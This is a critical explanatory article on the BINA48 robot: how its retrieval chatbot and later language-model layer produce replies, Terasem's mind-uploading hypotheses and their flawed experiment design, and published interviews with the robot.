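# BINA48 and the mind-uploading claims made for it

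## What BINA48 is and how it produces an answer

BINA48 is a robotic head and shoulders that can hold a simple spoken conversation. Hanson Robotics, which makes lifelike humanoid robots, built it for the Terasem Movement Foundation, a Vermont non-profit that began showing it in 2010. Its face and much of its talk are based on a living woman, Bina Aspen Rothblatt. Her wife, Martine Rothblatt, founded Terasem and commissioned the robot.

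Terasem wants to find out whether software could one day turn records of a person into a conscious version of that person, and it presents BINA48 as a first step. Bruce Duncan, who runs the foundation, has also described the robot as a digital artwork (Streaming Museum, *Meet Humanoid Robot Bina48, created with the mindfile of a human*, 2014), which is a more modest claim and easier to defend.

Terasem uses "mindfile" to mean a stored collection of a person's recollections, beliefs, attitudes, values, feelings and mannerisms, and "mindware" to mean the future software that would turn a mindfile into a working mind. Nobody had mindware when Hanson Robotics built BINA48, and nobody claimed to. For most of its history, the robot has run on a retrieval chatbot, a program that answers by selecting a stored passage that matches the input rather than composing a new one.

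### The commission

Martine Rothblatt is a lawyer and entrepreneur who conceived the satellite radio service for cars that became Sirius. She later led the development of a drug for pulmonary hypertension, the lung disease that doctors expected to kill her young daughter. She told Jon Ronson, in his GQ article *Robots Say the Damnedest Things* (2011), that these successes reassured her she was "not out to lunch on this cyberconsciousness thing". Cyberconsciousness is her word for consciousness that runs in software.

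The robot began with a conference talk in Chicago, which Rothblatt recalled on the public-radio programme Radiolab in 2011. She had spoken about what Darwin would have thought of artificial consciousness. As she came off the stage, David Hanson, a former Disney theme-park designer and the founder of Hanson Robotics, told her that his company made robots in the likeness of people. She asked him for a portrait of Bina that would include her personality, memories and the way she moves.

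Accounts differ on when work on BINA48 began. GQ reports that Hanson's staff began travelling to interview Bina in 2007. *Robot blurs biological boundaries*, in the local newspaper, the Addison Independent, dates the commission to 2008. In *Building Consciousness in BINA48* (Publika, 2019), Duncan said that Terasem became involved with Hanson in 2009. *'You, Robot'* (Kavner, 2012) reports that the design work took three years and the robot cost $125,000. Counting back three years from 2010 gives 2007, so the earliest date fits best.

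Hanson's team did the work in Plano, Texas. In 2010 the robot went to Terasem's office in Bristol, Vermont, and a year later the foundation moved to nearby Lincoln. Duncan has looked after it there, taken it to conferences in a suitcase and sat beside it in most of its public appearances. He came to Terasem by answering an online advertisement for a "digital software consciousness transmission engineer". He says Rothblatt judged him the least qualified applicant for that post and gave him another. His background is in education and conflict resolution, which matters a little because the fullest descriptions of the software come from him rather than from the Hanson engineers who wrote it.

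### The machine

The bust stops at the chest. Its skin is a patented rubbery material that Hanson calls Frubber. The Addison Independent and Talking Galleries' later *Bina48* both report 32 small motors under the skin. The motors turn the head and pull the face into 64 expressions. Hanson's team took the shape of the face from laser scans of Bina's own head and shoulders. Each eye holds a video camera, and face-recognition software identifies frequent visitors. A microphone picks up speech. The robot has no sense of touch or temperature. Duncan has conceded that this may be a serious gap, since nobody knows how much a human mind depends on having a body.

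All of BINA48's processing happens outside its head. In 2012, Kavner found the robot plugged into a desktop computer, and a second store of its data was in Texas. The mechanical parts have aged. Reed (2024), in *Sundance Review*, who saw the robot in a documentary, noted a drooping eyelid, jerky movements and a synthetic voice much less advanced than a current phone assistant's.

### Making the mindfile

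Bina's mindfile began with filmed interviews about her life, her opinions and the people around her. Staff transcribed the recordings, split the transcripts into passages and loaded them into a database. In Technology and Society's *Love, Philosophy, and Processors* (2017), Duncan explained that the software searches this database by keywords and tags. A hypothetical remark about roses might carry the tags "garden" and "hobby", so a question about either could retrieve it.

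A transcript records a person's words and little else. Her tone, timing and facial expressions are on the film, but a program that searches text cannot use them. Terasem's definition of a mindfile includes mannerisms, which a database of transcripts preserves mainly as turns of phrase.

Kavner reports over 20 hours of filmed interviews, which Duncan conducted with both Rothblatts. *Bina*, a page by the manufacturer, Hanson Robotics, gives a hundred hours. The two figures may count different things, since the company describes a hundred hours spent "compiling" Bina's memories and beliefs, which could include editing or interviews by Hanson's own staff. At an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute, 20 hours comes to about 180,000 words and a hundred hours to about 900,000. Either amount is a lot to have on record about one person, but it is a small sample of what she has said and thought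 in her life.

The robot also draws on a general database of small talk that Hanson's programmers supplied. Duncan told Publika that the result was "like 85%" Bina, but he didn't explain how he arrived at the number. In San Francisco, Ronson had interviewed Zeno, another of Hanson's robots, which has no connection to Bina Rothblatt. Zeno's reply to his first question included the words "I am feeling a bit confused. Do you ever get that way?" BINA48 says the same two sentences on the Radiolab recording of Ronson's visit to Vermont. They were evidently stock lines from Hanson's company, though a listener could easily have taken them as a sign of a bewildered mind.

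### From a question to an answer

In Vermont, Ronson asked the robot what the weather was like in London. It replied, "Current weather in London, England. 50 degrees and light rain." According to Duncan, the robot gets from the question to the answer roughly as follows.

1. The microphone passes the sound to speech-recognition software, which turns it into a line of text. In 2012 this was Dragon, an off-the-shelf dictation program. It works better once it has adjusted to a speaker's voice, and so Ronson had to read Kennedy's inaugural address to it first.
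2. A custom program takes the text and searches both databases, the mindfile and the small talk, for a passage that fits. It estimates how probable it is that each candidate is relevant.
3. If a candidate scores well, the program selects it, and the robot delivers it in a synthetic voice while the motors move the face.
4. If nothing matches, or only passages with low scores, the program looks for an answer on the internet.

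The London reply must have come by the last route or a similar one, because an interview filmed in earlier years could not contain that day's temperature. The sequence is less certain, because Duncan described it to Technology and Society in 2017, several years after Ronson's visit. In 2012 Kavner described the same three stores (small talk, encyclopaedic facts and Bina's recollections), but said they competed and interrupted one another in no fixed order.

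BINA48 answers a simple greeting in fewer steps. It matches "Hi, how are you?" to its small-talk database and gives a stock reply that contains nothing from Bina. According to Duncan, changing the greeting slightly to "Hi, how are you feeling today about life?" is enough to make the answer draw more on the interviews. The speaker doesn't notice the switch because BINA48 delivers both replies with the same face and voice.

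Conversations with BINA48 can also go wrong at the greeting. When Ramona Pringle, who interviewed the robot for Technology and Society, opened with "Hi Bina", ten seconds passed in silence. When she tried again with "Hello Bina. How are you?", the robot answered "Not half bad." Ronson's first hello set off a ramble about moving society forward and the robot's dress. Duncan suggested that the software might have trouble with the word "Bina". He switched the robot off and had Ronson repeat some phrases for the speech recogniser, and the next hello worked.

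An observer can only guess what BINA48's speech recogniser made of a sentence, but Zeno had a monitor that showed it. In a noisy hotel lobby, Ronson asked whether David Hanson was God, and the software rendered this as "If David uncertain dogs." Zeno replied, "That's a hypothetical question." The reply is a good match for a sentence that starts with "if", but the search had matched it to the wrong words. A reply can get a high relevance score and still miss the question, because the program scores the text it received, not what the speaker meant.

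Other failures come later in the chain. When Kavner asked BINA48 which planet was farthest from the earth, it replied, "That which is the farthest planet from the earth." This looks like a template, a stored sentence with a gap that the program fills with the speaker's own words, so the robot did slightly more than fetch a finished passage. The program matched the form of the question but not its content. Pringle had the opposite problem. She asked repeatedly about Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics and got silence or a change of subject, until one wording brought out all three laws in full. The answer had been available, but her earlier questions had not triggered it.

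Duncan told the Addison Independent in 2012 that a person had written everything the robot said, but nobody had decided in advance which piece it would say. Its answers were unpredictable enough to surprise even Duncan. But when such a system produces a sentence beginning with "I", the "I" was originally that of the person who spoke or typed the line, whether Bina Rothblatt in an interview or a programmer in Texas.

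### The number 48

Promotional material makes BINA48's computer sound more powerful. Hanson Robotics says the robot has "48 exaflops per second processing speed and 48 exabytes of memory". WEDO's *Bina48*, an undated event page, expands the name as Breakthrough Intelligence via Neural Architecture, 48 exaflops per second. An exaflop is a billion billion arithmetic operations a second, so the "per second" in both descriptions is redundant. An exabyte is a million terabytes.

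A good desktop processor of 2012 performed perhaps 100 billion operations a second, so it would take about 480 million of them to reach the advertised 48 exaflops. The advertised memory would need 24 million two-terabyte hard drives. No supercomputer on the TOP500 list, the standard ranking of the fastest machines, passed one exaflop until Frontier did in 2022, twelve years after BINA48 first appeared. El Capitan, which took first place in November 2024, scored about 1.7 exaflops, and the speed advertised for BINA48 is about 28 times that. The robot would also have had little use for so much memory, since the transcripts of a hundred hours of interviews would fill about five megabytes.

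The figures began as a target that no machine met at the time. Duncan told Publika that the name was an "aspirational description" of a future machine whose speed and capacity would exceed those of a human mind. The product page gives the figures in the present tense. GQ has a simpler explanation of the number, which is that Bina was 48 when work on the robot started. The two explanations could both be true if someone started with her age and chose the specifications to match, though neither Duncan nor Ronson says this.

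### The language model

The "neural architecture" in the name also came late. In October 2019, Duncan said that a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, had been added on top of the existing software within the previous two years. He had since heard the robot say things that were new to him. The network may have become better at finding old passages or may have been composing new ones, and his description is not clear enough to tell which.

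The larger change was the addition of a large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text and then composes new text word by word. Peter Sillen, who directed the documentary *Love Machina* about the Rothblatts and the robot, said in Science & Film's *BINA48 Meets ChatGPT in LOVE MACHINA* (2024) that ChatGPT had been "layered in" while he was filming. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the film premiered on 19 January 2024, so the upgrade happened between those dates. Sillen does not give a version, and the name ChatGPT does not identify a specific model because the product has run on several.

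Reviewers of the film disagree about what the upgrade achieved. The reviewer at SK on Movies called the difference in the robot's communication astronomical. Paste's *Ignore the Chatbot Behind Love Machina's Curtain* describes the replies as mostly too vague to count as answers and sums up the whole as "a Bina-flavored ChatGPT". Both reviewers were watching scenes chosen by an editor. Paste also mentions that the robot flew across the world to its makers for new technology, but doesn't make clear whether this was the same upgrade.

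"Layered in" suggests that the old databases stayed, and Talking Galleries lists "large language model integration" alongside the robot's customised algorithms. The language model could work with the old search in at least two ways. The search might find passages in the mindfile and pass them to the language model, which would write a reply from them, so Bina's words could shape every answer. Or the language model might take over only when the search fails, as the internet lookup once did, and many answers would then contain nothing from her. Either way, Duncan's rule of 2012 no longer holds, because the robot can now produce sentences that no human wrote. Fluent talk is also no longer evidence of a rich mindfile, because ChatGPT is fluent without one.

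Talking Galleries, on a page written after the film's festival run in 2024, presents the robot as a working part of Terasem's mindfile project. None of these accounts establishes where it is in 2026 or which model it now uses. They also omit the size of the databases, the scoring rule, the score below which the program rejects a passage, and what the language model replaced. Without those details, or a log that marks the origin of each reply, an outsider cannot tell whether a sentence BINA48 speaks came from Bina Rothblatt, Hanson's programmers or ChatGPT.

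## Terasem's experiment in rebuilding a mind from records

Terasem's projects are all built around two claims, which it calls the Terasem hypotheses. Streaming Museum gives them in the foundation's own terms. The first is that combining a detailed enough mindfile with future mindware may create "a conscious analog of a person". The second is that the analog can move into a biological or nanotechnological body and have experiences comparable to those of a human born in the usual way.

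Terasem has done little toward providing new bodies beyond storing material for them. In 2010 it began selling a $99 kit for collecting DNA, which it would keep in case someone could one day grow a new body from it. That body would be a genetic twin of the donor but would have none of the donor's memories. Everything personal would still have to come from the mindfile, so the whole scheme depends on the claim about mindfiles and mindware, which Rothblatt designed an experiment to test.

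### Records instead of a brain scan

Mind uploading means transferring or recreating a person's mind in a computer or other non-biological medium. The better-known proposal starts from the brain. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) describes one version, whole brain emulation, in which technicians would freeze a brain, record its neurons and their connections layer by layer, and load the result into a computer model that simulates how neurons behave. The alternative is to rebuild the mind from records of the person, which Chalmers calls reconstructive uploading.

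Terasem's approach doesn't require slicing up a brain, and people can start making their mindfiles now with a webcam and a keyboard. But a good enough brain scan would capture the machinery that produces a person's answers, including answers to questions nobody has ever asked. A mindfile holds only the answers the person happened to give, so the mindware would have to infer the rest.

Chalmers thinks a superintelligent AI might reconstruct much of a mind from limited records, because human minds are built to a common plan and much of the structure is known in advance. But his most hopeful case combines extensive video with detailed brain images, and Terasem's definition of a mindfile does not include brain images.

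### The "most sentient" robot

Talking Galleries describes BINA48 as created to demonstrate "the first step in the Terasem Hypothesis", and David Hanson told the Vermont weekly Seven Days in 2013 that the robot was a step towards capturing a person's identity. Without mindware, BINA48 could show only that a company could record a woman's recollections and have a machine recite them when prompted.

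Publicity for the robot went much further. In GQ in 2011, Ronson called it "the world's most sentient robot", at least half ironically. The web page for Radiolab's *Everyone Has a Solar* (2011), which was about the same visit, describes it as "purported to be the world's most sentient robot". The Canadian conference ideacity used the phrase without "purported" in the title of a talk, *Bruce Duncan Talks with the World's Most Sentient Robot, Bina48* (2013). Streaming Museum also uses it as a plain description.

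Sentience is the ability to feel. None of the four sources describes a measurement of it, though GQ mentions a consensus among people trying to build sentient robots that BINA48 was the best so far. Even if no robot could feel anything, BINA48 would still rank first, tied with all the others.

The people closest to the robot were more careful. Duncan told Seven Days, "I don't think anyone would say that Bina48 is 100 percent sentient," although he credited it with "shadow glimpses" of self-awareness. Rothblatt compared it to an automobile of the 1890s, which might splutter or blow up but could encourage the next Henry Ford. The comparison holds only if BINA48 is an early model of the right kind of machine, which depends on whether the hypothesis is correct.

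### The design of the experiment

Rothblatt first described a test in a July 2007 lecture, published in 2008 in Terasem's *Journal of Geoethical Nanotechnology*. Two psychologists would each interview a living person for 25 hours over a year. Two psychologists would later do the same with software supposed to be that person's revived consciousness. The teams would compare notes, and if they agreed, with a probability above 80 per cent, that the person and the software had the same consciousness, the software would count as the person's "conscious continuation".

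The lecture also describes how developers would create the software. A candidate program would take in the mindfile, extract "consciousness settings" from it and adjust itself to fit them. The developers would revise the program and try again until the result showed autonomy. They would then attend to its needs, such as access to information and communication, and prepare it for the interviews.

Rothblatt took the 25-hour figure from a standard in transgender medicine that required two psychologists to see a patient over the course of a year before a surgeon would operate. Those psychologists were judging whether the patient's wish for surgery was lasting, and did not need to establish that the patient was conscious.

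The 80 per cent came from the Self-Consciousness Scale, a questionnaire about how much people attend to their own feelings and to the impression they make. When undergraduates took it twice, two weeks apart, their scores correlated at 0.79 on the private section and 0.84 on the public section. These correlations measure how closely people kept their positions relative to one another across the two sittings. Rothblatt misread them as the probability that a person would produce the same score again. They also do not give the probability that two sets of interviews were with the same mind. The questionnaire cannot detect consciousness either, because a program could match Bina's score by repeating her stored answers.

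Rothblatt's fuller version, *The Terasem Mind Uploading Experiment*, appeared in the International Journal of Machine Consciousness in 2012. The sociologist William Sims Bainbridge, who wrote many of Terasem's questionnaires, quotes the paper's definition of the experiment in Terasem's *Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness* (2023). The experiment is a test lasting several decades, in which psychologists assess the original person by reviewing that person's digitised interactions and assess the software by interviewing it. The definition gives no role to a robot, so the psychologists could conduct the whole test by keyboard, without BINA48.

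The null hypothesis, which the evidence has to overturn, is the sceptic's view that a mindfile and mindware do not produce a consciousness comparable to the person's. Material for the test would come from two public websites. LifeNaut, which opened in 2006, lets anyone upload photographs, videos and writings and make a talking avatar. CyBeRev, short for "cybernetic beingness revival", relied more on personality inventories, and Rothblatt said in 2007 that it offered more than 100,000 of Bainbridge's questions. Each site had about 500 participants in August 2011. Two chatbot-based projects to develop mindware were then under way. A panel of psychologists would eventually interview the resulting software for a year.

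The 2012 design dropped the interviews with the living person. This makes the experiment much easier to run and allows for participants who die before any mindware exists, which is the point of the project. It also changes what the experiment compares. In the 2007 design, psychologists who had spent a year with a woman might notice that the software lacked her temper, even if she had never shown it on camera. In the 2012 design, they would know her only from the recordings, so software that copied the mindfile with all its omissions could pass.

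### Do the records pick out one person?

Rothblatt expects the experiment to succeed because she believes human personality varies along a fairly small number of traits. She adds that the information a person remembers amounts to only a few gigabytes, a small load for a modern computer. In her view, software could therefore try different combinations of traits against the mindfile until it found the best match to the person.

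A simple calculation is meant to show that even a few traits can produce many personalities. The number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*, ignoring order, is *n*! / (*k*! × (*n* − *k*)!). Choosing four items from 24 therefore gives (24 × 23 × 22 × 21) / (4 × 3 × 2 × 1), or 10,626, combinations.

If eight billion people were spread evenly over 10,626 personality combinations, about 750,000 would share each one. Choosing ten items from a list of a hundred would give about 17 trillion combinations, more than 2,000 for every person alive. But people would not be spread evenly, because traits go together, so many combinations would be nearly empty and others very crowded. In the survey of 5,081 United States residents that Bainbridge reports, self-ratings on "make friends easily" and "am skilled in handling social situations" correlated at 0.50.

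Bainbridge's results also cast doubt on the premise about traits. Psychologists often describe personality by five broad dimensions, the Big Five. Bainbridge found roughly those dimensions in the answers to 100 questions when he set his statistical program to find five, but he found 15 when he had it keep every dimension that met a standard statistical criterion. Bainbridge, who is a friend of the project, concludes that the Big Five are only a starting point for describing individuals in serious detail.

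The two things Rothblatt needs here are in some tension, since using fewer traits makes the search easier but also makes the result describe a type of person more than Bina Rothblatt. Even a unique description would not be enough, because a description can identify one person among billions, as a fingerprint does, without containing any of that person's memories.

The memories have to come from the other part of the argument, the few gigabytes. If the figure is three gigabytes, BINA48's interview transcripts, at about five megabytes at most, make up one part in 600. Video files are far larger, but most of their bytes describe pixels. Even if a hard disk could hold everything a person remembers, it doesn't follow that anyone has a way to get it onto the disk. The search for a "best match" doesn't help either, because it would return one even if all the candidates were bad.

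### The judges

Rothblatt concedes several weaknesses in the design. The judges are not blinded, so they know that they are interviewing software and whose mind it is supposed to have. They compare it with the mindfile, not the living person. No ethics committee exists to oversee the work, and the software cannot have consented to take part.

The experiment was not blinded, but the organisers could fix this fairly easily. They could give each psychologist transcripts from several programs, each built from a different person's mindfile, and ask them to match each transcript to the right person. If they did no better than chance, the mindfiles would have contributed nothing that the psychologists could recognise.

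Consent is harder to establish. In 2007 Rothblatt said it would be wrong to create a cyberconsciousness from the mindfile of someone who had not specifically agreed to it, and CyBeRev asked its participants whether they agreed. That agreement perhaps carries over if the software turns out to be the same person, but a new conscious being with somebody else's memories would not have consented. The organisers therefore could not tell whether they had permission to run the experiment until they knew its result.

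Rothblatt also proposes to keep psychologists off the panel if they deny that software can be conscious. A year of interviews would be wasted on a judge who had already ruled out one verdict. American courts follow a similar rule in capital trials, where they remove jurors who would never vote for a death sentence, but they also remove jurors who would always vote for one. Rothblatt's rule, by contrast, would admit a psychologist who was certain before the first interview that any sufficiently fluent program is conscious.

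The neuroscientist Anil Seth holds the view it excludes. In a talk reported in the University of Sussex's *Conscious machines?*, he argues that consciousness probably requires a living body, and that nobody could upload what it means to be him to a software program. Chalmers disagrees with such views, but he says there is nothing close to an orthodox theory of which systems can be conscious. The dispute is still open, and a panel chosen from one side can't settle it. It would be better to include both sides and ask them only whether the software's personality matches the records, which a psychologist can assess without any opinion about machine consciousness.

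### What a persuaded panel would prove

Even a fair panel could establish only that the software had persuaded its members. Software might talk exactly like a conscious person but feel nothing, and the interviews would not reveal the difference.

Rothblatt replies that functional equivalence is enough. Nobody has direct access to anyone else's experience, so people judge by what others say and do. Courts rely on expert witnesses to decide whether a defendant knew right from wrong, and doctors rely on them to decide whether a patient can consent. If software does everything a conscious person does, it seems arbitrary to demand more from it because it has no neurons. The 2007 lecture compares neurons to feathers, which people once thought necessary for flight.

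This is a fair point against anyone who insists that a mind needs neurons without giving a reason, but the examples are weaker than they look. An expert witness describes a defendant's state of mind to a court that already accepts that the defendant has a mind. Anyone on the beach could see that the Wright brothers' machine was off the ground.

Chalmers gives a stronger argument for a related conclusion. He imagines replacing a brain bit by bit with silicon parts that each do exactly what the old part did, so the person's behaviour never changes. It seems implausible that consciousness would vanish when a single neuron was swapped, and almost as implausible that it would fade while the person noticed nothing. He concludes that the finished silicon system would probably be conscious. His argument covers a system that reproduces the brain's causal organisation as well as its behaviour, but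 Rothblatt's panel would examine only behaviour. A program with an internal organisation nothing like a brain's, such as a large enough retrieval chatbot, might pass the panel's interviews, and Chalmers's argument would not apply to it.

Rothblatt also appeals to the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a scientific theory must be open to refutation. She argues that the Terasem hypothesis qualifies because the psychologists might judge that a program is not conscious. But that judgment would count only against that program. The hypothesis is that a conscious analog *may* be created with *future* software, so after any failure its supporters can wait for better software, as the 2007 procedure prescribes. Popper pointed out that a claim that something exists somewhere, with no limit on where to look, cannot be refuted. To meet his standard, Terasem would have to name a particular program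 and a date.

Personal identity is a further problem, since software could be conscious without being Bina Rothblatt. Chalmers gives the example of a perfect twin with the same organisation and the same kind of experiences as his own. If someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would still be dead. He says an optimist would see a reconstruction of Einstein from records as Einstein waking from a long coma, while a pessimist would see it as at best a copy. He leans towards optimism about uploading in general but is unsure. He cites a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers in which 38 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that a person would survive teleportation into new matter, and 31 per cent thought it would be death.

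BINA48 is an unpromising case even for some optimists about mind uploading. On one theory, a person continues as whichever later being is most closely related to them. Bina Rothblatt was alive when Hanson's team copied her, and as long as she lives, she has a far better claim to be Bina Rothblatt than any software does. Terasem's word "analog" avoids this difficulty, since an analog of a person need not be that person. The difficulty remains for the lecture's phrase "conscious continuation" and for the promise of escaping death.

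### Where the experiment stands

The interviews cannot begin without mindware. In Terasem's *Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness* (2025), Ruben Novoa, a neuroradiologist and vice-president of Terasem's religious branch, writes that no true mindware exists. BINA48 already had its language model by then, so he evidently doesn't count that as mindware. He suggests that a future version might join language models to ACT-R, a program that psychologists developed to simulate the steps of human thought.

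Terasem has had more success collecting records. Seven Days reported that LifeNaut had 30,000 users in 2013 and, in a later article, that it had more than 45,000 contributors. Novoa reports that Duncan and the developer Matt Stevenson finished merging CyBeRev into LifeNaut in 2024 and carried over expanded versions of Bainbridge's questionnaires. He estimates that a strong mindfile takes 20 minutes a day for about five years, or about 600 hours, which is six times the largest figure for BINA48. Terasem Movement Incorporated, which ran CyBeRev, no longer exists, and Terasem lists LifeNaut and BINA48 under the foundation. The contents of the journal's next issue are mostly about space and include no results from the experiment.

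Researchers who were not pursuing immortality have run something close to the testable part of Terasem's experiment. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for two hours each. They gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to answer survey questions as that person would. The participants answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart. On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the model matched participants' answers 85 per cent as well as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. When given only demographic details, the model scored 71 per cent, so the interviews improved its predictions, but by less than the 85 per cent figure alone suggests.

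Tianyi Peng and colleagues (2025) reported a less favourable result in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Further Opportunities for Improvement*. They built imitations of people from their answers to several hundred survey questions, rather than from interviews, and compared them with the same people in 19 new studies. The imitations were about 75 per cent accurate, but so were imitations that used demographic details alone. The correlation between the imitations' answers and the people's own was only about 0.2. A model can be right most of the time by giving the most common answer among similar people. The correlation measures how well it captures the differences between individuals, which a mindfile is supposed to preserve.

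## What happened when people talked to BINA48

Terasem's panel of psychologists has never met, but journalists, academics and an artist have talked to BINA48. Their published accounts are the best public evidence of what the robot could do. This evidence is uneven because most of them printed only excerpts, which tend to leave out the silences.

### Amy Harmon, 2010

Harmon, a national correspondent for The New York Times, interviewed the robot for a video the paper released in June 2010. She introduced herself by giving her name and job. The robot told her that she was more than her profession. Harmon agreed, saying she was also a mother, and the robot said, "Right on!"

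The media scholar Shelleen Greene (2016) describes this exchange in *Bina48: Gender, Race, and Queer Artificial Life*. She suggests that the robot may have drawn on the mindfile, since Bina Rothblatt has four children, and that it and Harmon briefly seemed to find common ground in motherhood. That may be so, but "Right on!" suits almost anything people say about themselves, so it is weak evidence that the program had connected the word "mother" with Bina's life.

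Tobe (2010) singled out a better reply in *Sense, think and act*. When Harmon asked what it was like to be a robot, BINA48 answered, "Well, I have never been anything else." Bina Rothblatt cannot have said that about being a robot. Either a developer wrote the line, or Bina said it about something else, such as being a woman, and the search matched it to the form of Harmon's question.

Such moments were rare. Gizmodo's *Sweet old lady robot head infuriates the New York Times* reported that the robot was easily confused and kept complaining that it was having a bad day, and that Harmon wanted to "throttle" it. According to The Mary Sue's *New York Times' Interview With A Robot Gets Awkward, Stays Awkward*, Harmon had lost some credibility, which seems harsh given that the robot was the one struggling to hold a conversation.

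### Jon Ronson's three hours

Ronson's visit to Vermont is the best documented, because he wrote about it for GQ and Radiolab broadcast some of his recordings. The two versions don't quite agree. In the article, the robot says the "explanation" for why it wants to visit Vancouver is too complicated to give, but on the recording the word is "answer". The synthetic voice was also hard to make out. In the article, the robot calls Martine Rothblatt its "timeless love", while the radio transcript has "time of love". These problems make it risky to base an argument on a single word of BINA48's.

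After the garbled greeting, the restart and the voice training with Kennedy's speech, the robot gave Ronson a clear "Nice to meet you, Jon." The repair was quick and added nothing to the mindfile, so much of the earlier nonsense probably came from the speech recogniser, or from a program that needed restarting, rather than from Bina's records.

The robot's replies over the next three hours were still mostly random. When Ronson asked what electricity tasted like, it replied, "Like a planet around a star." It told him that its manager had taught it a song and offered to sing it. When he accepted, it said, "I can handle almost anything but that." The offer closely resembles one made by HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, so it was probably a programmer's joke. The refusal contradicts the offer, apparently because the program chose each reply to fit the latest input, regardless of what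 it had just said.

On the recording, Ronson also asks, "Do you have a soul?" BINA48's reply includes the question "Doesn't everyone has a solar?" Most likely, the recogniser heard "solar" and the program put that word into a template, as it seems to have done with Kavner's question about the farthest planet. Zeno, the other Hanson robot that Ronson interviewed, made a similar slip. When he asked whether it would like hands and legs, it offered to tell him a Hindu legend. When Ronson repeated his question about the soul, BINA48 said it couldn't think of anything to say.

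In GQ, however, the solar line comes at the end of the day and answers no question. If the robot said it then as well, a misheard question would not explain why it repeated the line. Ronson told the story a third time in the Mail & Guardian's *The new age of making friends* (2012), where he printed the line as a direct answer and left out the sentences around it. He wrote there that he could not tell whether the robot's oblique replies were awesome or meaningless, and the omission makes "awesome" slightly easier to believe.

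Ronson asked BINA48 for its favourite book, and it named *Gödel, Escher, Bach* by Douglas Hofstadter, a book about minds and formal systems that programmers love. Ronson doubted that Bina would have chosen it and asked Duncan whether someone at Hanson Robotics had slipped it in. Duncan said that BINA48 had more than one "parent". Bina was its "higher key", but Hanson's staff had influenced it too. He said that the robot chose to move between these influences and that this was a sign of intelligence. A program that ranks passages by relevance would move between them in the same way without choosing anything, because some of the best-scoring passages would be Bina's and others would not.

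### The brother

Late in the day, Ronson asked where the robot had grown up. "I grew up in California, but my robot incarnation is from Plano, Texas," it said. Bina is unlikely to have described herself this way, so a developer probably adapted her answer. When Ronson asked about the childhood in California, the robot said that it had become the mother of everyone else in the family and that its brother was a pain. He asked why, and it changed the subject at first but told him when he insisted.

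The brother had been a medic in Vietnam, where he spent more than a year on the ground and saw friends killed. He did well for about ten years afterwards, until around the birth of his second child. Then he drank, lived on the street and called only to ask for money. Their mother set him up in apartments and twice went bankrupt because of him. The family had not heard from him for some time and thought he might be dead.

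Ronson felt his heart pound. He told Radiolab that it was like looking at a great Renaissance portrait in which the real person suddenly appears.

The story was almost certainly a set of passages from Bina's filmed interviews. It has the asides of someone talking to a camera, such as "I'm a realist." When Ronson said "Let's talk about your brother," he gave the search an obvious word to match, and his next question repeated "crazy" from the robot's reply. Martine Rothblatt later told him in New York, "It's all true." The mindfile had preserved a real memory, and the robot had retrieved it at the right point in the conversation. This is the best result for Terasem in any of the published conversations, though a well-indexed video of Bina could have achieved the same thing.

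It also shows a problem with giving a person's memories to a search program. Duncan had told Ronson that the Rothblatts were very shy of the media and that he had practically no chance of meeting either of them. Yet the robot told him a painful family story because he asked for it twice. The program had only the wording of the question to go on, so it couldn't decide, as Bina could, whom to tell about her brother.

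The clarity did not last. In GQ, the robot fell into a loop about solars, a plan for a robot body and its love for Martine. On the radio, it went from telling the story to saying it felt "a bit confused", a line Zeno had also used. BINA48 also said "I can't think of anything to say", and Zeno said "I can't think of anything to say about that". These overlaps suggest that the two machines shared stock lines, though nobody at Hanson Robotics confirms this in either account.

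Both lines look like fallbacks for when a search finds nothing useful. Zeno had a longer one, in which it apologised for being "kind of out to lunch" and promised to get upgrades and daydream less. The remarks about bad days that irritated Harmon may have come from the same set of fallbacks. When Ronson asked at the end whether the robot had enjoyed talking to him, it said it hadn't. Martine Rothblatt suggested it might have Bina's shyness.

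### What they made of it

Ronson was moved by the story of the brother, but he did not change his mind about the robot. He told Radiolab that it was not conscious and that believing otherwise was wishful thinking. Rothblatt was upset when Ronson mentioned that the robot sometimes complained of being lonely, and she said she had asked Duncan to spend more time with it.

When the interview started badly, Duncan suggested thinking of BINA48 as a three-year-old who gets distracted, doesn't answer and seems to live in another world. The comparison describes the experience of interviewing BINA48 quite well but doesn't explain it. BINA48 gave a composed account of a veteran's decline, which a three-year-old couldn't do, and it became more attentive after someone read Kennedy's inaugural address aloud, which wouldn't work on a child. The comparison also implies that the robot would mature as a child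 does.

Robert Krulwich, one of Radiolab's hosts, asked David Hanson whether he would live to see a real double of a human being. Hanson put the likelihood at "somewhere between 90 and 98 percent" but gave no calculation. He also said that a much more stable version of BINA48's software would be ready in about two weeks. He had explained in GQ that his larger hope was to keep adding information to Zeno until the robot "may awaken" and begin to develop by itself.

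Ronson replied in the Mail & Guardian that encyclopaedias don't burst into life, so there was no reason for robots to do so. That is a good reply to the idea that enough information will come to life by itself. But Hanson also said that his team was looking for the right software formula, which an encyclopaedia lacks, and he had not found it. Hanson's forecast covers the rest of his life and could still come true, but the robot he had built gave little reason for a figure as high as 90 per cent.

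### Later conversations

Ramona Pringle's conversation with BINA48, which Technology and Society published in 2017, reads much better than Ronson's. Pringle, a media professor in Toronto, had met the robot many times. She condensed the transcript but kept the robot's replies unaltered and in order. The question about Asimov's laws took her ten attempts, and the published version does not show them all, so some of the improvement since 2010 may come from her editing.

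The replies Pringle printed are long and often eloquent, but they contradict one another. BINA48 told her, "I'm a robot, I know this is true," and a little later that it was not a robot. It described its emotions as very rudimentary, then claimed deep feelings and said that anyone who refused to accept them would be "kind of a monster". Pringle took the contradictions as a human quality. A database written by several people who had not agreed on what the robot was supposed to be would also be likely to produce them.

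In one of the best passages, the robot lamented the mechanisation of human life and warned that people were growing cold faster than their planet. Pringle said she agreed. The passage repeats, almost word for word, a letter that Albert Einstein wrote to his friend Otto Juliusburger in 1946. Somebody had evidently put the text in the database, and BINA48 repeated it as if it were its own opinion, without mentioning Einstein.

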